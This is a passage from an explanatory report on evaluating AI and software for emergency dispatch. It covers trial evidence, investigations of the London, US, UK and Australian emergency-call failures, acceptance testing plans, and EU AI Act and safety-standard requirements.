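Decisions were also faster with the advice. The median time from pressing the button to dispatching the ambulance was 96 seconds with the advice and 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they didn't test why decisions were faster. Perhaps the nurses and dispatcher had less to discuss, which could be dangerous if a nurse knows something about the patient that isn't in the model's input.

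The trial used deaths and hospital admissions in a secondary outcome, but only as signs that a patient had needed the ambulance first. It didn't test whether patients recovered better.

### Why reviewers rated MADLAD at high risk of bias

Lee and colleagues rated MADLAD at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns". The review's main text doesn't explain either rating, but the MADLAD paper describes several problems that could justify the high-risk rating.

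Dispatchers could see which group each decision was in, and some may have tried again when the software withheld its advice. The intervention group had 969 decisions and the control group had 876, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. The software kept repeated requests about the same patients in the same group, but dispatchers could get a new random assignment by adding another patient. The researchers excluded 350 decisions as protocol violations, mostly because the dispatcher ran another comparison with the same patients before sending anyone an ambulance. Of these 350 decisions, 200 had started in the control group.

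Such retries could bias the result in either direction. If dispatchers retried mainly when they found the choice difficult, the control group would lose some of its hardest decisions, which would make the software look worse than it was. The patients in the two groups were at least similar in age and sex.

The trial excluded another 250 decisions because a patient declined to take part after receiving a letter about the study. Together, the two exclusions removed about a third of the 1,845 randomized decisions.

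Each vital sign was also missing from the ambulance records of 11% to 14% of patients. Spangler and colleagues filled most of the gaps with hospital measurements from the next 24 hours and estimated the rest statistically. The main result had a reported P value of .047, and they acknowledge that it can become non-significant with a different random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws used in the estimates.

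Even complete measurements are an imperfect test of the decision. If the patient who has to wait gets worse before a crew arrives, a choice that was right when the dispatcher made it can count as wrong.

The team had planned for 1,500 decisions but stopped at 1,245 so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. That is less worrying than stopping because the results had just become significant, but it reduced the trial's power. The team also retrained the model twice on newer data, so the result is an average over three versions.

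In the trial's favour, the improvement of 5.8 points is close to the 5 points the team had predicted from pilot data. The team also pooled the statistical estimates, which was more cautious than the method in the protocol. The software probably helped a little, but another trial could easily find no effect.

### Why trials this small can't rule out rare harms

A data monitoring committee oversaw MADLAD and identified no safety problems. But dispatchers saw the advice in only 660 of the analysed decisions, so by the rule of three the true rate of serious incidents could be as high as 1 in 220. That limit holds only if staff noticed and reported every incident.

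Showing that software is no more dangerous than the present service takes far more cases than putting a limit on its failure rate, because people also make mistakes and the trial has to compare two rates. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose software doubles the rate of a fatal error from 1 in 10,000 calls to 2 in 10,000. The trial would need about 235,000 calls in each group, nearly eight times the 29,956 failure-free calls that support a 99.99% claim. The example city could collect them in just under 16 months by randomizing every call. If the error affected only cardiac arrests, at the same rates, the trial would take 184 years.

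The video trial, with 18,745 calls, was much larger than MADLAD and found no increase in deaths or intensive care admissions. This is useful evidence that video does not often cause such harm. But if video caused a fatal error on 1 call in 10,000, there would be a 44% chance that none of the 8,124 calls in the video group had one. Calls to the same dispatcher also tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of independent calls.

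Small benefits to patients are just as hard to detect. Suppose that alerts raise recognition of arrests from 90.5% to 93.1%, as the Copenhagen counts suggest, and that recognition raises a patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Overall survival would then rise by 0.26 points. If survival started at the European rate of 11.7%, a trial would need about 240,000 arrests in each group to detect that rise. Collecting that many at the Copenhagen trial's rate would take almost 1,000 years. The closest thing to a patient outcome in that trial is the share of patients whose hearts started beating again, which was 31.8% with alerts and 28.9% without. The paper lists this only among the patients' characteristics.

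Trials of this size can detect large effects on common outcomes. *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a review of ways to reduce delays in treatment, describes a Stockholm trial of a system that located volunteers and sent them to nearby cardiac arrests. The trial included 667 arrests, about as many as the Copenhagen trial. The share of patients who got CPR from a bystander before the emergency services arrived rose from 48% to 62%. The review cautions that improvements like this don't always improve survival.

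Drug trials have the same limitations. Singh and Loke (2012) point out in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* that trials done before a drug goes on sale have little power to detect rare, serious harms and leave out high-risk patients. MADLAD left out children, patients who needed lights and sirens, and anyone without a valid Swedish identity number, which would include most tourists. Dispatchers also had to exclude decisions that depended on distance or on conditions at the scene, such as a patient lying outdoors in the cold. These rules protected patients and made the comparison cleaner, but they removed some of the cases in which following the model could do the most harm.

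Researchers also rarely choose a harm as a trial's main outcome, as *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* notes. The Copenhagen trial counted recognised arrests, and MADLAD counted correct choices between waiting patients. If a false alert in Copenhagen had sent the doctor's vehicle across the city and another patient had died waiting for it, that death would not have affected the trial's result.

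## Investigations of dispatch and emergency-call failures

A trial will usually miss a failure that happens once in several years, but when one occurs, a regulator or official inquiry may reconstruct it minute by minute, as happened after failures in London in 1992, the United States in 2014, the United Kingdom in 2023 and Australia in 2025. Only the London case involved software that chose ambulances. In the other three, callers couldn't reach the people who would have sent help. In all four, equipment kept running for at least part of the time callers went without help, so an uptime figure would not have reflected much of the disruption.

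### London, 1992: wrong positions and a runaway queue

At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began relying on software to choose which ambulances to send. The software tracked the vehicles by radio, and crews pressed buttons on a terminal to report what they were doing. Staff had already used it for months, but they also had paper copies of each call, and a human allocator for each of three areas could override the software. Managers now took away the paper, ran the whole city as one area and told staff to use only the software's choices. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) calls this "a high risk move".

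The software needed nearly perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free, but it didn't get this because the radio system had blind spots, busy crews forgot to press the buttons, and some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Early in the morning, there were few calls and staff could cope with the errors. As calls increased, the software sent several ambulances to one incident or passed over the nearest one. It also put calls that already had an ambulance back on the waiting list, because it had no record of the crew's progress.

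Each problem generated an exception message for staff to handle, and unhandled messages generated more. Messages scrolled off the top of the screen, and at one stage staff cleared the whole queue to speed up the system, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. The software also took longer to propose an ambulance as the nearest free ones got further away. Patients still waiting rang again, and the average time to answer a call peaked at around 10 minutes.

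Some invented numbers show how such a queue can run away. Suppose that 50 new messages arrive every hour, staff can clear 45, and every two messages left over generate one more each hour. Then

backlog = 1.5 × last hour's backlog + 50 − 45

After eight hours, about 246 messages are waiting, compared with 40 if leftover messages generated no others. Staff would never have fallen behind with only 40 new messages an hour, so a test at that level would not have revealed the problem. But once the backlog passes 10, which takes less than two hours, it keeps growing even if new messages drop back to 40 an hour.

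The inquiry rejected managers' suggestion that the two days had been unusually busy. Ambulances carried fewer patients on both days than the October daily average, and calls were only 6% above average after adjusting for repeat calls. On the afternoon of 27 October, staff went back to the earlier, partly manual method.

According to the inquiry, the computer "did not fail in a technical sense" on either day, so its uptime would have been close to 100%. An assignment success rate might have looked good too, since it would have counted a patient who got two ambulances as a success. One allocator was reportedly assigning ambulances without sending them. More dispatch messages reached the ambulances' terminals than before because managers had told staff to keep radio conversations to a minimum, but without those conversations nobody corrected the wrong assignments. The trouble did show in the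 share of ambulances arriving within 15 minutes, which fell well below the October average.

The danger was visible beforehand without sophisticated statistics. On the morning of the launch, the project had 81 unresolved fault reports, including two in a category for faults that would stop the system from working in live operation until fixed.

The computer itself failed a week later, shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November. It slowed down and then locked up, and restarting the workstations didn't help. About three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in code that used a little of the server's memory every time the system dispatched a vehicle and never released it. The second server should have taken over, but the supplier had set up the switchover only for the fully paperless version, and nobody had tested it with the printers that staff were now using. Staff listened to the voice recordings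 to make sure they had lost no calls, then moved to paper. The disruption was small because it was the middle of the night.

The inquiry stated that, as of February 1993, no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a patient's death. It asked the media outlets that had reported that up to 30 people might have died because of the October delays to make that clear. This doesn't prove that the delays harmed nobody, but the inquiry's findings don't support the figure of 30.

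The inquiry still thought automated dispatch could work in London, but recommended introducing it in stages, with the software only suggesting ambulances until staff had complete confidence in it. Schneider, Poulton and colleagues (2020), in *The Application of Market-based Multi-Robot Task Allocation to Ambulance Dispatch*, report that a 2006 upgrade also failed and that a newer system had worked since 2012. London's dispatchers could consult the newer system's recommendations but still assigned ambulances themselves.

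### United States, 2014: a counter reaches its limit

Intrado ran a routing centre in Englewood, Colorado, that passed 911 calls to local emergency centres. Some of these centres used an older type of telephone circuit, and the software used a counter to number every call to those centres. At 11:54 p.m. Pacific time on 9 April 2014, the counter reached the maximum its programmers had set, and the software stopped assigning calls to those circuits.

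The FCC's *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), an investigation by the American communications regulator, found that more than 6,600 calls failed to reach an emergency centre over about six hours. The failure affected 81 centres, which served more than 11 million people in seven states. The regulator believed that nobody had died as a result.

The software did raise alarms, but Intrado took hours to understand them:

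| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:54 p.m. | The counter reaches its limit |
| 12:54 a.m. | The first low-level alarms go off |
| 1:35 a.m. | A county centre in Washington State tells its telephone company that some calls aren't getting through |
| About 2 a.m. | Intrado grasps the scale of the failure after CenturyLink, the company it worked for in Washington, reports an outage there |
| About 6 a.m. | Intrado finds the problem and moves the calls to its other routing centre, in Miami |

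(A footnote in the report puts CenturyLink's warning at about 1 a.m.)

The software issued several thousand alarms for calls that didn't go through but classed every one as minor, a default setting that Intrado's administrator had accepted. The system would have moved calls to Miami automatically only if it had registered a serious fault. Intrado's engineers also lost time on a separate 911 outage in Oregon, which they wrongly thought had the same cause. Once they moved the calls to Miami by hand, service returned almost immediately.

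In Washington, Minnesota and North Carolina, 5,618 of 6,410 calls (88%) failed. Of the 2,347 landline callers, 709 (30%) got through, compared with only 43 of the 3,598 mobile callers (just over 1%). The regulator thought the successful calls had probably gone through Miami.

Six hours without service is 0.07% of a year, so a Washington centre with no other trouble could have reported 99.93% availability for the year. Intrado provided some kind of 911 service to more than 3,000 centres, so it could have reported average availability of about 99.998% even with six hours lost at 81 of them. A check of only whether the Englewood equipment was running could have found nothing wrong, because calls to centres with newer, internet-based connections still went through.

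The FCC later concluded that basic safeguards would have prevented the outage. CenturyLink agreed to pay a $16 million fine, and Intrado agreed to pay $1.4 million.

### United Kingdom, 2023: a switch that made things worse

BT's agents answer every 999 call in Britain, ask which service the caller needs and transfer the call. At 6:24 a.m. on Sunday 25 June 2023, their system began to malfunction. *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024), a statement by the British communications regulator Ofcom, traces the malfunction to an error in a server's configuration file. Agents' computers restarted as soon as a call came in, the system logged agents out, and calls dropped during transfer to an emergency service.

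Agents reported the problem straight away, but BT did not declare an incident until 7:02. According to the *Post-Incident Review into disruption of the Public Emergency Call Service* by DSIT, the British technology ministry, BT decided to move to the backup system at 7:25 and tried to do so at 7:31. The attempt failed because, according to Ofcom, the instructions were unclear and the team didn't know the procedure well. The partial failure then became total, and nobody in the country could reach 999. BT took 15 minutes to realise that the switch had failed and another hour and four minutes to complete it.

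BT emailed the emergency services at 8:01 a.m., 97 minutes after the trouble started. The government heard about it from other people by then or soon after, before BT formally notified the ministry at 9:45. The backup system worked from 8:50, but it couldn't handle the demand properly and didn't automatically supply callers' locations, so staff had to ask for them. BT finished moving calls back to the main system at 4:56 p.m.

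During an outage of BT's 999 emergency call service, nearly 14,000 call attempts from 12,392 callers failed. Deaf people who rely on BT's text relay service couldn't make any calls through it, including to friends and family. The emergency services had no confirmed reports of serious harm, but Ofcom considered the potential harm "extremely significant". Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) found that BT had broken the law by failing to prepare tested procedures and an adequate backup. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million, which included a 30% discount for admitting liability.

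BT could have calculated several headline figures for the year, assuming that nothing else went wrong:

| What counts as failure | Share of the year's time or calls | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time when nobody could get through (79 minutes) | 0.015% | 99.985% |
| Failed attempts (about 14,000, against 35 million calls in 2022) | 0.04% | 99.96% |
| Time from first fault to full recovery (10 hours 32 minutes) | 0.12% | 99.88% |

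DSIT describes the 79-minute outage as the first nationwide loss of 999 since the service began in 1937. One such outage in 86 years would mean an availability of 99.9998%, but for most of that time the service ran on equipment that BT no longer uses.

Measuring BT against its official target would also have missed much of the failure. Ofcom expects BT to answer 95% of queued calls within five seconds. Under that wording, a call still counts as answered if it drops during the transfer, and calls that never enter a queue are excluded.

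### Australia, 2025: only the emergency calls failed

At about 12:30 a.m. on 18 September 2025, the Australian telephone company Optus began upgrading a firewall, which controls traffic on its network. Engineers should have rerouted calls first. According to RNZ's account of a review that Optus commissioned from Kerry Schott, a business executive, Optus gave its contractor Nokia incorrect instructions, and Nokia chose and approved a method that shut down key equipment without rerouting the calls. TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, reports that staff had assessed the upgrade as low risk.

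Ordinary calls took another route through the network, but calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, did not. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that 605 people tried to call Triple Zero across South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* puts the share of failed calls at about 75%, which would be roughly 450.

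The Optus emergency-call failure lasted almost 14 hours, and the company's senior teams didn't know about it for more than 13. Customers had told Optus call centres early in the day, The Edge Singapore reports, but nobody passed the warning to the right people quickly enough. Stephen Rue, Optus's chief executive, said network readings had shown nothing abnormal after the upgrade and the company didn't specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*.

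The success rate for Triple Zero calls in the affected areas was about 25% that day, but a success rate for all calls would have been almost useless for detecting the failure. A network that carried 4.5 million calls in those 14 hours could lose 450 emergency calls and still connect 99.99% of the total. Over a month, the loss would be too small to notice in the overall rate.

As a backup, a phone should connect an emergency call through another company's network when its own can't carry it. In this outage many emergency calls failed to connect that way, which Schott called "most troubling". Perhaps the phones didn't look for another network because Optus's still seemed to be working. Optus has begun testing phones with help from a university, starting with Apple and Samsung models.

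Early reports linked four deaths to the outage. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) says two were related to calls that didn't connect, and The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review* attributes the same figure to Schott. The link is much more direct than in the London press stories, but it doesn't by itself show that an ambulance would have saved either person.

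Optus accepted all 21 of Schott's recommendations. When her review came out in December 2025, the communications regulator and a Senate committee were still conducting their own inquiries, according to Ground News' *Australia's Optus September Outage Review Flags Urgent Protocol Gaps*. After an Optus outage in November 2023, the government had already accepted 18 recommendations from an earlier review, including one for a custodian to oversee the whole Triple Zero service, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure.

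### What the failures have in common

The same weaknesses appear in several of the cases:

| Failure | What operators could see | What happened to the backup | Did extra demand make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 26–27 October | Growing queues of messages | Managers had removed the paper system | Yes, from repeat calls |
| London, 4 November | Frozen screens | The second server didn't take over | No |
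| United States | Thousands of minor alarms | It worked, after six hours | Not reported |
| United Kingdom | Calls cutting off | The first switch failed, and then the backup struggled | Yes, probably from repeat calls |
| Australia | Normal readings | Many phones didn't move to another network | Not reported |

The American and Australian failures lasted so long partly because the operators were monitoring equipment and general traffic instead of completed emergency calls. In the American case, however, TCS, which supplied routing instructions for calls from Comcast's customers, normally received a request for the caller's location from the emergency centre after each call arrived. On the morning of 10 April, it noticed that it had sent far more routing instructions than it had received location requests. This comparison can reveal a failure whatever the cause, because it shows whether calls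 are reaching the emergency centre.

Optus could have used an equally simple check, such as an alarm that goes off when at least five of the last ten emergency calls have failed. With 75% of calls failing, any ten calls would have a 98% chance of triggering it. If 1% of calls fail on a normal day, independently of one another, the chance of a false alarm from any ten calls is about 1 in 40 million. At the average rate of 605 calls in 14 hours, ten calls would arrive in about 14 minutes. There would have been fewer calls in the early hours, but the alarm would still probably have gone off long before breakfast.

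Emergency call centres often can't easily tell when calls are failing to reach them. In northern California, none of the affected centres that got their service from Verizon noticed the 2014 outage, and officials learned of it only when the FCC's staff contacted them. In a thinly populated county, an hour without calls can be normal. If a centre averages one call an hour at night and calls come at random, it has a 37% chance of receiving none in a given hour. A centre that averages 20 an hour has only a 0.7% chance of receiving none in 15 minutes, so its staff should become suspicious much sooner. British control rooms noticed a sharp drop in calls during BT's total outage, and it worried them.

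Shared causes of failure disabled several layers of backup. A Washington emergency centre that lost service could once have relied on its neighbours, but in 2014 the neighbours depended on the same routing centre in Colorado and lost service too. BTW Media, a technology news site, reports that Ofcom's full decision describes three identical nodes in BT's main system, each able to carry all the traffic. A calculation that treated the nodes as independent would have made a national failure look almost impossible. The article does not make clear how one configuration error disrupted the service despite all three nodes, but identical nodes can easily share a faulty file or respond to it in the same way.

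With two of the faults, every success also brought the system closer to failure. In London, each dispatch used up some memory, and in Colorado, each call used up a number. This undermines the usual way of testing reliability, which assumes that each call has the same chance of failing. If a counter stops at 1 million, the system will pass a test of 29,956 calls without a failure 33 times in a row. After the millionth call, every call that needs a number will fail. Restarting the system before each test might also reset the counter and hide the fault. The London inquiry thought that conventional testing would probably not have found the memory problem.

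An unrehearsed backup may not help, and BT's made the situation worse for more than an hour. Trying it was still reasonable, because at 7:25 the main system was dropping calls for a reason BT couldn't identify, and the backup was the obvious remedy. BT's mistake was to have left staff with poor instructions for a procedure they hardly knew. A rehearsal with the main system deliberately disabled would probably have exposed this problem, as well as the missing switch to London's second server.

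Rehearsals also need to test the backup with more than normal traffic. DSIT reports that those involved widely believed that people who had failed to get through kept trying, and that this contributed to the delays for the rest of that Sunday. If they were right, a backup with just enough capacity for an ordinary Sunday morning would be too small during such a failure.

### What case reports can't measure

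These investigations are good evidence that certain kinds of failure can happen, but they don't show how often. Nobody publishes an inquiry into a firewall upgrade that went smoothly or a switch to a backup that callers never noticed. The reports don't give the total number of similar events, so readers can't tell whether four failures occurred in 40 events, which would be a scandal, or in 4 million, which would be an excellent record.

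Even a complete record would leave the rate very uncertain. With one national failure of the 999 service in 86 years, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about one in 3,400 years to one in 15 years.

Investigators mostly study large, sudden failures, partly because of reporting rules. In 2014, the FCC's general threshold for reporting was an outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes. A fault that lost one emergency call in 1,000 might never meet that threshold, yet the example city would lose 365 calls a year. Classification errors are even less likely to lead to a national inquiry, because they harm patients one at a time and each case can look like an individual misfortune. The four investigations therefore provide little evidence of how often AI software might mistake a cardiac arrest for a faint.

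Hindsight can also make it hard to tell which mistakes mattered. Schott's review identified at least ten before and during the Optus upgrade. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on a blog about software failures, notes that some engineers had missed meetings about the planned work, and it criticises the review for departing from the software industry's practice of investigating failures without assigning blame. Engineers probably miss meetings before many upgrades that go well, so finding out whether missed meetings make failure more likely would require counting them before successful upgrades too. The case that the missing reroute mattered is much stronger, because without it the calls had nowhere to go when the equipment shut down.

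Estimates of how many people a failure affected can also change during an investigation. The first count of failed calls in the American outage was about 4,300, a third below the later figure of more than 6,600. DSIT's provisional count of British callers who couldn't get through was 9,641, 22% below Ofcom's 12,392, although the two may have used different methods. BT tried to ring back the callers on the provisional list and asked the police to follow up those it couldn't reach, but 253 remained out of contact. DSIT therefore could not have known what had happened to every caller when it reported no confirmed serious harm.

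## What evaluation should precede reliance on a dispatch system

A dispatch centre can look for many such faults before any caller depends on the software. It makes sense to start with documents and recordings, which put nobody at risk, and leave live use until last.

### The claim and the hazards

The vendor and the centre first have to agree on what the software is supposed to achieve. In the example city, a usable version of the 99.99% claim might read: "Between 1 January and 31 December, version 4.2 alerted a suitable crew within 60 seconds of receiving an address and a code, for 99.99% of all emergency requests. The total includes requests that the software rejected, that staff took over or that arrived during maintenance." This wording counts failures that a looser claim would leave out. It also makes clear that the vendor does not promise that the code was right.

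The team next carries out a hazard analysis, which lists the ways each step of dispatch could harm someone. For every step, the team asks what would happen if the output were missing, wrong, late or sent twice, and how to test the safeguard against each failure. Dispatchers and ambulance crews should take part, because a vendor's engineers may not know, for example, that two streets in the city are called Mill Lane.

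| Fault | Possible harm | Safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The address check picks the wrong Mill Lane | The crew drives to the wrong side of the city | The call taker reads back the district | Recorded calls from every duplicated street name |
| The log shows an assignment but the crew got no alert | Nobody goes | An alarm sounds if no crew accepts within 30 seconds | Disconnect a crew's terminal |
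| The software gives a gasping patient a low priority | The ambulance arrives too late | The call taker can raise the priority | Recorded arrests in which the patient gasped |
| Two crews get the same job | The next caller waits longer | The dispatcher sees both assignments | Cut the network link in the middle of an assignment |

A hazard analysis can catch faults that no sample of calls would reveal, such as a counter that will reach its limit in eight months, but it covers only the hazards that someone on the team thinks of.

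### Tests before the software controls anything

A random sample would contain few of the calls on that list, so the centre has to collect them deliberately. If the list has 20 dangerous kinds of call, the centre could gather 299 recordings of each, 5,980 in all. Handling all 299 correctly supports a success rate of at least 99% for that kind of call. It may be unrealistic to expect this in all 20 groups, though, because a system that failed on 1 call in 1,000 in every group would have only about a 0.25% chance of handling all 5,980 correctly.

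The centre should therefore decide before the test what it will do if the system fails. If the vendor fixes the fault and then passes a retest on the same 299 recordings, it may have fitted the software to those recordings. The centre can guard against that by keeping a second set that the vendor never sees.

External validation on the centre's own archived calls comes next. It can reveal that a model has learned another city's accents and street names, or that an alert threshold suits a different base rate. The centre should freeze the version and the threshold before testing, because a threshold tuned to the test calls will perform better on them than on later calls.

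Shadow mode then exposes the software to today's bad phone lines, incomplete addresses and late data. But it is a poor test of how the software chooses ambulances, because its choices aren't carried out. Suppose the software picks ambulance 7 at 9:00, but the dispatcher sends ambulance 12. At 9:05 ambulance 7 is still free, so the software can pick it again for another patient. After a few hours, the log contains a sequence of choices that the software could not have made if it had been in charge. A simulation that carries the effects of each choice forward can fill part of this gap. Shadow mode also doesn't show how dispatchers would react to the software's advice.

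Load tests and fault-injection tests are meant to find equipment failures. In a load test, the centre might send simulated calls at three times the rate of its busiest hour, and keep sending them on schedule however slowly the system responds. In a fault-injection test, engineers deliberately cause faults, for example by stopping a server, loading a damaged map file or freezing the feed of ambulance positions. With ten components, they could test all ten single faults and all 45 pairs in 55 hours, at an hour each. They should use a duplicate system, or divert real calls first.

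The system should pass only if requests keep reaching crews and an alarm reaches someone who knows what to do. The failures in London, Colorado and Britain showed that a spare system is not enough to ensure either.

### An acceptance plan for the example city

Suppose the example city is considering letting the software send ambulances to cardiac arrests without waiting for a dispatcher. The city's evaluation plan might define a miss as an arrest for which the software alerted no suitable crew within the time allowed for the code it had received. The plan would count every arrest confirmed by ambulance or hospital records, including those where a dispatcher intervened. The software would pass if it had no misses in 3,000 consecutive arrests.

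At 2,555 arrests a year, that takes about 14 months. A result with no misses puts the true miss rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the same zero-failure bound that applies to all calls, but it does not show that the rate is below 0.01%. The city could claim that the software handles at least 99.9% of cardiac arrests, which would still allow two or three misses a year.

The plan can also reject good software, so the city might prefer to allow one miss in a longer test:

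| True miss rate | Chance of no misses in 3,000 arrests (14 months) | Chance of at most one miss in 4,740 arrests (22 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Software with a true success rate of 99.99% on arrests would fail the shorter test about a quarter of the time. The longer test reduces that to 8% but takes another eight months. The city must choose which test to use before the first call.

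Neither test is suitable for evaluating how well the software recognises cardiac arrests. A model that missed 15% of them, as Copenhagen's did, would have about a 97% chance of failing within three days. The city should instead set a minimum sensitivity and a limit on false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 80%, the software would have to detect about 81.3% of a year's arrests.

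The city can collect its 3,000 arrests in shadow mode, but they would then support only a claim about what the software would have done. Pooling data with other cities would shorten the wait, since six cities of the same size would have 3,000 arrests between them in about ten weeks.

Pooling assumes that the software works equally well everywhere. In the ten-week test, each city contributes 500 arrests. Suppose that five cities never have a miss, but the sixth has an out-of-date map and misses 0.6%. The average miss rate is then 0.1%, and the chance of a clean test is

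0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If five cities missed no cardiac arrests and the sixth missed 0.6%, a pooled test with equal numbers of cases from each city would have a 5% chance of finding no misses, the same chance as if all six missed 0.1%. A pooled test with no misses therefore supports an upper limit on the miss rate of 0.1% for the six cities together, but only 0.6% for any one of them. At 0.6%, the sixth city would miss about 15 arrests a year.

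Cities that pool their results should run the same version with the same settings, agree on what counts as a miss, and publish each city's results as well as the total. Even then, pooled results are better evidence about bugs in the shared code than about maps, radio coverage or staffing, which differ between cities.

### Live use and the way back

Live use should begin with the software giving advice that dispatchers can ignore. It might then control low-urgency calls in one district, and cardiac arrests only after it has passed the acceptance plan. Staged use can catch what shadow mode misses, including how dispatchers react and how the software's choices affect which ambulances are free later. The centre should write down in advance what would make it go back a stage, such as one lost cardiac arrest or two hours of slow alerts.

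A city can return to human call taking when the software fails only if it has enough call takers. Suppose it gets 80 calls in its busiest hour and each call taker can handle ten. It needs eight call takers without software, or four if software handles half the calls. If managers cut the shift to four and the software is down for that hour, 40 callers will be waiting by the end of it, even if nobody calls twice. A city that relies on people to take over therefore can't save the whole cost of those four posts.

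As a fallback, a dispatch centre could keep some staff on call or arrange for a neighbouring centre to help, provided the neighbour doesn't depend on the same software. People get worse at tasks they no longer practise, so a regular shift without the software would give dispatchers practice and show whether the fallback works.

An independent auditor can catch errors that the vendor and the centre have missed or would prefer not to count. The auditor needs the raw logs and the freedom to choose which calls to check. Random sampling won't find many missed cardiac arrests. In the example city's detector results, 511 of the 355,707 calls without an alert were arrests, so a random sample of 300 of them would have only about a 35% chance of including one. Matching every call to hospital and ambulance records would find far more.

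Monitoring then has to continue as long as the software is in use. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, lists a system that alerts people when performance drops. In the example city, a detector with 80% sensitivity should catch about 168 of the 210 arrests in a 30-day month. An alarm set to go off when the monthly count falls below 156 would give a false warning in about 1.8% of months. If an update cut sensitivity to 70%, the alarm would have about a 90% chance of going off at the end of the first month, but the detector would already have missed about 21 more arrests than it would have at 80%.

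To catch such a drop sooner, the centre should replay its recorded calls through every update before installing it, and put larger changes through shadow mode again. An urgent security patch may have to go in after a shorter test, with more staff on duty.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes parts of this sequence compulsory. According to *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, from the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), the Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatch.

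A system stays in this category even when a person makes the decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples, includes software that listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call taker judge how severe it is. Software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords falls outside the category. So does AI that carries emergency-call traffic across a network, "even if it may affect the availability of services". Three of the four failures in the previous section happened in call delivery, so a centre that tested only what this part of the Act covers could miss a major danger.

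The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a vendor to test a high-risk system before putting it into service, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the instructions for use to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, which leaves open whether a cardiac arrest detector should have a sensitivity of 80% or 95%.

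A detector that never raises an alert can still have a high declared accuracy, so a buyer should insist on sensitivity as well. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, urges vendors to avoid "misleading statements" about performance. A recital can guide how a court reads the law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

The Act also doesn't generally require an outside check of dispatch software. The European Commission's *Article 43*, as worded before the July 2026 amendments, has vendors of such systems assess their own compliance and requires them to do so again after a "substantial modification". For systems that go on learning in use, changes that the vendor planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A centre that wants an independent audit, or a replay test after every update, should write it into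 the contract.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets 2 December 2027 as the start date of these duties for this category. Older systems come under the Act only if their design changes significantly on or after that date, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public dispatch centre that installed software in 2026 and has not significantly changed its design could therefore have until 2030 to comply.

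### Voluntary standards and guidance

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems, is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It grades safety functions in four levels, and the figures show why a percentage can mislead. For a function needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, one failure in 10,000 demands (a 99.99% success rate) is on the boundary between level 3 and level 4, the highest. For a function in frequent use, the standard instead counts dangerous failures per hour. Level 1, the lowest, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

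At 99.99%, the example city's system would fail 36 or 37 times a year. If all these failures were dangerous, they would be about 400 times too frequent for level 1. If only failures on cardiac arrest calls counted, and failures were spread evenly over all calls, one would occur about every four years, which is still too often for level 1. A vendor could make the same software look fit for the most demanding work by quoting the table for rarely used functions. The standard also covers how engineers specify, build and check a system, so a low failure rate alone would not earn a level.

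DECIDE-AI is a 2022 guideline for reporting small, early studies in which AI advises clinicians treating real patients. Researchers who follow it report which version of the software was used, how users learned to work with it, how often they agreed with it, what errors occurred and what changed during the study. The guideline would suit the stage when dispatchers first see a system's advice. But it covers only reporting and sets no pass mark, so a study can follow it fully even if the software is unfit for use.

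A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. If the city claims that staff can take over when the software stops, the safety case should cite the rehearsals, so that a reader can see if there were none. Safety cases are voluntary in some fields, but NHS standards in England require them for health software from both the maker and the organisation that uses it.

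People can also use a safety case to defend a decision they have already made. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft with 14 people on board, concluded in 2009 that those preparing its safety case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A dispatch vendor with a long clean record could easily assume the same about its system. An independent reviewer should therefore look for evidence against each claim.

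American 911 centres have less specific guidance. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)* (2025), from the federal cybersecurity agency, calls for "significant evaluation" of how AI tools affect operability, security and resilience, and how well they work with other systems. NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the federal telecommunications agency, is a collection of case studies and sets no requirements.

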